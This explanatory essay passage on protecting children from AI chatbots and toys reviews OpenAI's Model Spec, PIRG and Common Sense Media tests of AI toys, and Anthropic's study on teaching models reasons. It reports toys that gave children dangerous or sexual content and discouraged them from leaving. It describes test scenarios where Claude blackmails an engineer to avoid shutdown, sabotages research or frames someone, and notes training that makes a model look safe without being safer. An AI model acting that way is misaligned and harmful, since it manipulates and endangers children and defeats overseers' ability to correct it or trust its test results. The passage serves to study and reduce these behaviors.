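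The new foundation, faithfulness to what the user intends, is harder to apply to a child. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). On his reading, the model should warn users who are about to make a mistake and then let them make it. That is reasonable for an adult who wants to send an angry email, but ChatGPT also warned and then helped the supposed 13-year-olds, whose requests were much more dangerous. The Spec's firm safety limits should block some of those requests at any age. For the rest, a teenager's protection depends on the under-18 principles, and therefore on OpenAI's estimate of the user's age.

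Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This would matter a lot for teenagers. A 16-year-old athlete who asks how to lose five pounds before a match is harder to answer than a 13-year-old who asks where to buy drugs, since a refusal may send her to a worse source and a plan may start an eating disorder. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes, so even a good example shows only how OpenAI wants them to behave.

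### Tests of AI toys

Small children are now talking to language models through toys. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published in November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG tested four of these toys: Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket; FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear; Miko 3, a robot; and Robot MINI, a small plastic robot. Data Privacy and Security Insider puts the age range for such toys at 3 to 12, but the principles OpenAI published in December 2025 cover users only from age 13.

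Kumma, which did worst, told testers where to find dangerous household items such as knives and pills, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The National (2025) reported that it also gave instructions for lighting a match and that some of its sexually explicit conversations lasted more than ten minutes. FlowingData (2025) quoted PIRG's testers as writing that one toy brought up sexual ideas they hadn't mentioned. Two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go. That has the same effect as autoplay, though the tests don't show whether the makers intended it.

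The day after the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, Kumma. FoloToy carried out a safety audit, made changes and put the bear back on sale. In December PIRG found that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. PIRG still warned that toy makers' safeguards vary in quality and can fail.

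In a separate study, Common Sense Media tested the plush alien Grem, the stuffed dinosaur Bondu, and Miko 3. It found that 27% of the toys' responses weren't appropriate for children, including some about self-harm and drugs, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Some toys may also tell children they "love" them. The 27% depends heavily on what the testers asked, so families shouldn't expect the same rate in ordinary play. But a toy for small children shouldn't give such answers to anyone, including an adult who is trying to prompt them.

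Fairplay was among the groups that warned against AI toys in general that November. Franz, who runs a program there, told NPR that nobody can expect young children to avoid the harm themselves (OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025)). A parent can also check less in advance than with a video, because the toy produces each answer only after the child says something. OpenAI has published safety policies that outside developers can use in their own products, but these are for teenage users.

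### Examples, rules and reasons

PIRG's second test showed that FoloToy had fixed the faults PIRG had named, but not whether the bear would now handle a dangerous subject that nobody had tried. A study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that how a model handles untested subjects depends partly on how developers correct it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from tests in which an AI agent faces a fictional dilemma at work. It might, for example, be able to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, the model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of it in different ways. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

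| Extra training | Size | Misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with answers that more often discuss ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same approach with more cases | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

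The second and third rows come closest to comparing rules with reasons. The cases were similar and the model behaved well in all of them, but it learned much more from answers that explained why. However, training on cases like the tests didn't improve the results of separate automated audits for other kinds of misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can make a model look safe on a test without making it much safer in general.

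The advice in the last row was quite different from the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only advised. Training on this advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases similar to the tests, and that model also did best in the broader audit. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehavior was 19%, so advice about ethics did little good unless the answers were carefully written.

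In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The model then resorted to blackmail in 19% of tests, down from 65%.

We should be careful about applying these results to chatbots that children use. The experiments tested older Claude models for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A model that passes those tests may still flatter a lonely 13-year-old. The training also used examples of behavior with and without reasons, which isn't quite the same as giving a finished chatbot a written rule.

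Even so, the study supports using exact rules and reasons for different purposes. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards. A ban on romantic roleplay with minors is similarly narrow, and a company doesn't need to wait for the model to work it out from principles. Reasons should help more with requests that the rules don't list, such as the athlete's question about her weight.

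Having to give reasons can also help the people who write the rules. If Meta's staff had been required to explain why a chatbot should be allowed to flirt with a child, someone might have removed the rule that allowed it. But if a company teaches a model a bad reason, the model may apply it in many more situations than a bad rule would cover.

### Where chatbots differ from recommenders

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling content is different from producing it. YouTube could blame strangers for the dentist cartoon, but Meta's chatbots wrote their own replies. Meta is therefore more clearly responsible for the result, and it also has more control because it can train the model to write something else.

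Chatbots don't have uploaders competing for a place in their answers, the way makers of fake cartoons competed for a place beside Peppa Pig. Outsiders can still interfere when a model reads material they wrote, and Mowshowitz notes that the new Model Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk. But the user is often the one who pushes hardest against the rules. A teenager who gets a refusal can say the question is for a school project, and rewording a question is as easy as changing the title of a video. Unlike a dishonest uploader, the teenager is the person the rule protects, so banning the account might remove someone who needs help.

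A chatbot can ask what the user means, which gives it an advantage over a recommender that can't ask a three-year-old why she is still watching. For example, it can ask the athlete whether her coach or doctor knows about her plan. She may lie, but many teenagers will answer honestly.

The biggest difference may be that a conversation can continue for weeks. Suppose each reply from a chatbot has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful reply is about 2% over 20 replies but about 86% over 2,000. In practice the replies aren't independent, because the model bases each one on the conversation so far. If earlier replies played along with a dangerous idea, the next one may take it further. Some chatbots also remember earlier conversations. OpenAI found that this memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

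A test that scores single replies can therefore miss the same kind of problem that a check on single videos misses. Testers could look for it by having software pose as a child over thousands of messages, then comparing how the chatbot answers the same risky question on the first day and after a month.
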